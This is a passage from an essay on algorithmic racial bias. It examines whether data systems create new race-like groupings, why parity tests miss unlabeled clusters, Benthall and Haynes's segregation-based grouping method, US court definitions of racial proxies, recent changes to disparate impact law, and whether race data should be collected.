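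Predictive policing is a better example than advertising because its groupings have consequences people can feel, such as being searched in the street. But if the zones mostly coincide with Black neighbourhoods, the simplest explanation is that the software has reproduced old racial divisions. Crichlow quotes the geographer Brian Jefferson, who takes roughly this view and holds that computers have brought the racial classifications of earlier centuries into data. Officers in a zone can also see the people there, and may treat white and Black residents differently.

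Crichlow recognises that people are still racialised by their appearance. The article discusses *2015*, a 21-minute video from 2019 by the artist American Artist, which shows Brooklyn through the windscreen of a police car. Forecasting software directs the car towards crime "hot spots", and a facial recognition system scans some of the people on the pavement. Crichlow reads the film as showing that racialising people by appearance and racialising them through data reinforce each other. This fits Phan and Wark's position that facial recognition coexists with post-visual processing, but it makes it harder to say how much of the harm comes from the data formation alone.

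Crichlow also doubts whether "race" is still the right word, and asks whether "we need a new kind of language" for groupings that often overlap with the old racial categories but are not limited to them. Crichlow draws on the philosopher Achille Mbembe, who argues that the exploitation Black people have suffered since the Atlantic slave trade is becoming the condition of poor and powerless people everywhere.

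Mbembe's argument fits the 60 people outside A fairly well. They receive treatment that lenders developed for a racial group, though no one regards them as members of it. It seems at least as accurate to say that a racist practice has spread to people of other races as to say that a new race has formed around them, and the first description accounts for the same facts without a new category.

### What the experiments can show

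The experiments on Facebook give much stronger evidence that data systems recover old racial categories than that they create new ones. In Speicher and colleagues' test of lookalike audiences, for example, Facebook's tool reproduced the racial skew of lists that did not record race.

However, the researchers could hardly have found a new category with this method, because they began with the races on North Carolina's voter records and measured the results with Facebook's labels for ethnic affinity. A grouping that cut across those races would have looked like noise or a weak correlation with one of them. The result therefore supports Phan and Wark's claim that a system can racialise people without racial data, but leaves their claim about new categories mostly untested.

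To test this claim properly, researchers would need to identify clusters of people whom a system treats alike, without using race to define them, and follow the members over time. They would have to check whether the members fare worse than other people of the same race and income, and whether this happens with several institutions or only one. A positive result would show only that the system had produced a new disadvantaged group. To show that the group was racial, researchers would also need evidence about how other people regard its members.

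Outsiders would struggle to run such a test on Meta. Under the 2022 settlement, the company may not offer housing advertisers any targeting option whose name describes a protected group or is "semantically or conceptually related to" one. The government has 30 days to object to the name of a new option. Gamal points out that this rule treats the problem as one of naming, while the settlement protects Meta's confidential information and leaves the company largely in control of how it forms the groups. The government would have no racial name to object to if a data formation matched no existing race.

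## What the argument means for measuring and correcting algorithmic bias

The usual way to check a system for racial bias is a parity test, which compares how often people in different racial groups get a particular outcome. In the simplest version, demographic parity, a system passes if it refuses the same share of each group. Somebody has to record each person's group before the test can begin, so the test covers only groups that someone has already named. If Phan and Wark are right that data processing creates groupings without names, a system could pass and still treat one of those groupings badly.

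### A cluster that the test misses

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them in group A. Its system picks out a cluster of 100 applicants with similar online habits, refuses them all and accepts everyone else.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In group A | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 80 | 720 | 800 | 10% |

The two rates are equal, so the system passes, although nobody in the cluster can get a loan. To see the pattern, a researcher would have to add a column for the cluster and compare refusal rates, which are 100% inside it and 0% outside.

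That contrast alone doesn't show that the system is unfair, because any system that refuses people refuses 100% of the people it refuses, and a researcher can always describe them afterwards as a group. An objection needs further grounds, for example that people in the cluster are at least as likely to repay as other applicants. Suppose 90% of them would repay, the same share as in A and among everyone else. The lender has then turned away 90 good borrowers, 18 in A and 72 outside it. That is 10% of the good borrowers in each group, so the system also passes a second common test, equality of opportunity, which covers only people who merit the good outcome. The lender may never notice the mistake, because it has no repayment records for people it refused.

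The example also doesn't show that anything racial has happened. In their 2024 chapter, Phan and Wark tie race to associations between features of data, but this cluster has no association with A, which makes up 20% of both the cluster and all applicants. The earlier cluster of 100, with 40 members in A, was associated with A, but a parity test would detect it because the refusal rates were 20% for A and 7.5% for other applicants. The weaker a cluster's link to the recorded categories, the harder it is to detect with a parity test and the harder it is to call racial.

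An important exception arises when people already treat a group as a race, or something close to one, but the lender's form doesn't list it. If the cluster consisted of all the town's speakers of a minority language, and the form put 20 of them in A and 80 under "other", the lender would have shut out a whole community, but the test would still show 10% for both groups.

### Building groups from patterns of segregation

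Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, propose a way to fill in A without recording anyone's race. Like Phan and Wark, they draw on Omi and Winant's theory of racial formation. They describe a cycle in which institutions assign people to racial categories and society then separates people along those lines. These groups get unequal housing, schooling and work, and the inequality makes the categories look real.

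Benthall and Haynes argue that this puts designers in a dilemma. A system that ignores race will learn racial inequality from its data, while a system that uses racial statistics treats the categories as facts about people and helps to preserve them. Their example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones, and a long debate followed. But ProPublica had taken the defendants' races from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, and few people asked how the sheriff's staff had assigned them.

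Their alternative has five steps:

1. Describe each person with a list of yes-or-no features relevant to physical appearance, class and national origin. Photographs might supply the first kind.
2. Add up the lists of everyone who lives in the same area, and scale the totals so that large and small areas are comparable.
3. Find the combination of features on which the areas differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component.
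4. Score each person on that combination, and put everyone above a chosen threshold in one group.
5. Use this group as A in a parity test, or in software that corrects unfair outcomes.

A second version uses social ties and adds together the features of each connected pair of people.

Suppose a town has two areas. In one, 90% of residents have dark skin and 80% rent their homes. In the other, the figures are 10% and 20%. In both, 15% were born abroad. The first principal component of these figures gives dark skin a weight of 0.8, renting 0.6 and foreign birth 0. A dark-skinned renter therefore scores 1.4, a dark-skinned homeowner 0.8, a light-skinned renter 0.6 and a light-skinned homeowner 0. If the group is everyone who scores above 0.7, it consists of all the dark-skinned residents. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds the light-skinned renters, and raising it to 1 removes the dark-skinned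 homeowners. Whoever sets the threshold still decides who belongs to the group, even though the method uses no racial labels.

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system when they proposed it. They acknowledge that its groups might not match any recognisable race, and that critics could then say it fails to address racial inequality. But they would also count it as a benefit if the method revealed a segregated group not yet recognised politically, which brings them close to Phan and Wark.

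Phan and Wark's argument would still raise two problems for the method. Benthall and Haynes look for race where it has formed before, in bodies, neighbourhoods and friendships. People who browse late at night and use prepaid phones may live all over town, in which case the method would miss them. Benthall and Haynes could add browsing data, but they would need a new reason to call the resulting groups race-like.

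The other challenge is that Benthall and Haynes's method also classifies people inductively, sorting them into race-like groups they cannot see. By Phan and Wark's account, it would therefore probably produce data formations of its own. Benthall and Haynes could reply that the groups exist to protect their members and would change as segregation changed. That is a fair defense of the groups' purpose, but a landlord could use the same list of members to refuse them housing.

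### What counts as a racial proxy

Most work on algorithmic bias takes the protected groups as given and asks how a system comes to disadvantage them. Barocas and Selbst's influential 2016 article is an example. As Zuiderveen Borgesius summarises it, the article identifies five ways a system can discriminate by accident. Its developers may choose a bad target to predict, label their examples in a biased way, collect unrepresentative data, select the wrong features, or rely on proxies. For instance, an employer might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition will count against them, however well they do the job.

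Barocas and Selbst also noticed that choosing a target sometimes creates a new class of people, such as "good employees". They were concerned about how such classes affect groups that the law already protects, whereas Phan and Wark think a new class may itself be racial.

Even with the protected groups fixed, American courts have not agreed on what makes something a proxy for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* compares several of their answers:

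- **Purpose.** Hawai'i let only descendants of people who lived there in 1778 vote for the trustees of an agency that managed resources for Indigenous Hawaiians. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that ancestry was a proxy for race, because the rule had the same purpose and operation as a racial one. The state had objected that a white person with one sixty-fourth of the right ancestry could vote, and that a wholly Polynesian person whose ancestors arrived later could not.
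- **Correlation.** In *Williams v. Dart*, a sheriff in Chicago had refused to release people whom judges had granted bail. He held more than 80 people in this way, about four in five of them Black. The appeals court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies, but said that nobody had explained how pending charges would work as one.
- **Immutability.** A company withdrew a job offer from a Black woman who would not cut off her locks. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, the appeals court sided with the company, since a hairstyle, unlike hair texture, is something a person can change.

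Justice Clarence Thomas set a stricter standard in 2023, arguing that laws for "freedmen" after the Civil War were race-neutral because some Black Americans had never been enslaved.

The landlord hid an ad from the fans of four pages, 98% of whom were in group A. Whether those fans count as a proxy for A depends on which of these definitions is used. They would count under the correlation definition, and under the purpose definition because the landlord wanted to exclude A. They would not count under the immutability definition, because anyone can stop following a page, or under Thomas's standard, because four of the 200 fans were outside A. The cluster of 100 that passed the parity test would not count under any of the four definitions unless the lender had a racial purpose.

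Some economists have tried to avoid the question of definition by statistically removing the effect of race. They first train the system on all the data, including race, so that it can separate the effect of race from the effect of, for example, arrest history. When the system makes a prediction about a person, they give it the average value for race in place of that person's own. Gamal objects that, as in Thind's case, the supposed proxies helped to define race. Nineteenth-century census officials, for example, had instructions to classify people of mixed white and Indian descent partly by whom they lived among.

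The history is accurate, but it is a stronger reason not to call the result "race-neutral" than not to use the method. Removing correlations with race might still reduce the number of Black applicants who are unfairly refused, but it would not help the cluster of 100, which does not correlate with race.

### Disparate impact law in the United States and Europe

Another approach is to look at results, as American law does in disparate impact claims. These claims challenge a neutral practice that falls much more heavily on a protected group, and the plaintiff does not have to prove intent. Even if the defendant justifies the practice, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the defendant refused to adopt. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. In 2015 the Court confirmed that they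 also apply to housing.

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, call disparate impact the main legal framework for bias that arises without intent or racial labels, but they think it is weakening. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it as far as possible, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs had been unable to sue under those rules since 2001, so enforcement depended on the government.

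In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions. In one, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability. If that is correct, a lender that refused 20% of A and 7.5% of everyone else would face no such claim under that Act. In the other, it concluded that guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026).

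The law has changed less than this suggests. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion on employment does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. Nor does the opinion bind the courts. The greater threat may come from the Supreme Court. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, it narrowed a voting rights law that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results, and told courts to focus on present-day intentional discrimination. The ruling does not change employment or housing law for now, but Banks and colleagues think its reasoning could spread.

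This would affect efforts to correct bias as well as lawsuits over it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination against the candidates who had passed. An employer that runs a parity test, finds a gap and retrains its software to close it might face the same accusation. The legal scholar Pauline Kim disagrees, arguing that such retraining does not classify anyone by race. An employer would also seem to face less legal risk than New Haven did if it fixed the software before any applicant had relied on it.

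Parity tests can also conflict. Suppose 20% of A would default on a loan, compared with 10% of everyone else, because members of A have inherited less wealth. A lender that predicted every default correctly would refuse 20% of A and 10% of the others, and would fail demographic parity despite making no errors. To refuse 10% of each group without refusing any good borrowers, it would have to lend to half the members of A who would default. Banks et al. say that disparate impact law gives courts little guidance on such choices, though they also cite public policy research in which making predictions fairer had a negligible effect on accuracy.

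None of this helps the cluster of 100, because disparate impact law protects only listed groups. European law has the same gap. In the study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most non-discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics such as skin colour. They do not apply if a system sorts people into new classes that do not correlate with those characteristics, even if the result is unfair and deepens social inequality. He recommends considering new rules sector by sector, since what counts as unfair may differ between insurance and policing.

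Banks and colleagues see the same problem in American law, but are wary of treating every group created by an algorithm like one with a long history of subordination. That caution seems right, since a legislature could protect borrowers from arbitrary refusals without deciding whether the people refused are a race.

### Does every classifier discriminate?

In their companion article on Facebook, Phan and Wark quote the geographer Louise Amoore, who writes that "an algorithm must necessarily discriminate to have any traction in the world" because algorithms work by giving some features more weight than others. Phan and Wark also say that racial discrimination "is what personalisation is designed to do". If these claims are right, parity tests would be of little use.

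A classifier doesn't discriminate wrongfully just because it gives some features more weight than others. A spam filter does this when it separates advertisements for diet pills from letters, and nobody is wronged. Zuiderveen Borgesius avoids the confusion by using "differentiation" for telling things apart and "discrimination" for doing so wrongly. If every classifier discriminates, people can't use the word to decide which ones to fix.

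Phan and Wark say they use "discrimination" to mean both discerning differences and separating people by imposing distinctions on them. Their best defense of using both meanings is that on a platform like Facebook the first leads to the second, because grouping people by likeness in a segregated society also separates them by race.

This is persuasive as a claim about advertising in the United States, and the experiments on Facebook's lookalike audiences and ad delivery support it. But it depends on facts about American society, so it can't establish that discrimination is a necessary part of classification. The word "designed" also goes too far, because Meta's Variance Reduction System reduced the racial skew of housing ads even though the ads still went through a personalised auction. Personalisation seems to produce racial separation by default, but a company can reduce that separation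 if someone measures it.

### Whether to collect race data

Measuring algorithmic bias requires data on race, and the American government may soon collect much less of it. In May 2026 the EEOC submitted a proposal to end large employers' yearly reports on the race and sex of their workers. *Race-Conscious Data* (Lin 2026) treats this as part of a wider effort to suppress information about race, which makes racial harm harder to remedy. Lin imagines a Louisiana suburb where the tenants nearest a polluter are mostly non-white and those in cleaner buildings are mostly white. The local estate agents say income explains the difference. Without figures on race and income, the tenants near the polluter would struggle to prove them wrong.

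Opponents of collecting racial data say the categories misdescribe people. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the second Trump administration, objected that sorting employees by race puts them into crude categories that don't fully reflect their heritage. Phan and Wark, like Benthall and Haynes, also doubt that racial categories describe people accurately, but they want to expose racism, not stop employers from tracking it.

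The doubt has a serious basis. In *The Political Theory of Data*, Koopman (2021) argues that the format of a record has political effects before any algorithm uses it, because the format determines what can count as data and who can be counted. Koopman's main case is redlining in the twentieth-century United States, which housing officials carried out using forms and equations with race built into them. Labels can also change the people who receive them, as when someone a psychologist calls anxious begins to think of themselves that way. Benthall and Haynes add that civil rights law had to reuse the categories of segregation to fight it.

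Even so, the case for collecting data on race is stronger. Facebook did not ask its users for their race, but advertisers could still exclude them by race. The lack of data mainly made the exclusion harder to measure, so Speicher and colleagues had to use voter records from North Carolina.

An organisation can reduce the risk of fixing racial categories in place. It can keep the race data away from the system that makes decisions and use them only for audits. It can let people choose more than one category, as the American census has done since 2000. Benthall and Haynes also recommend recording who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances, so that later users don't mistake it for a permanent fact about the person.

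An audit of this kind would still miss the cluster of 100, which only a search that did not start from race could find.
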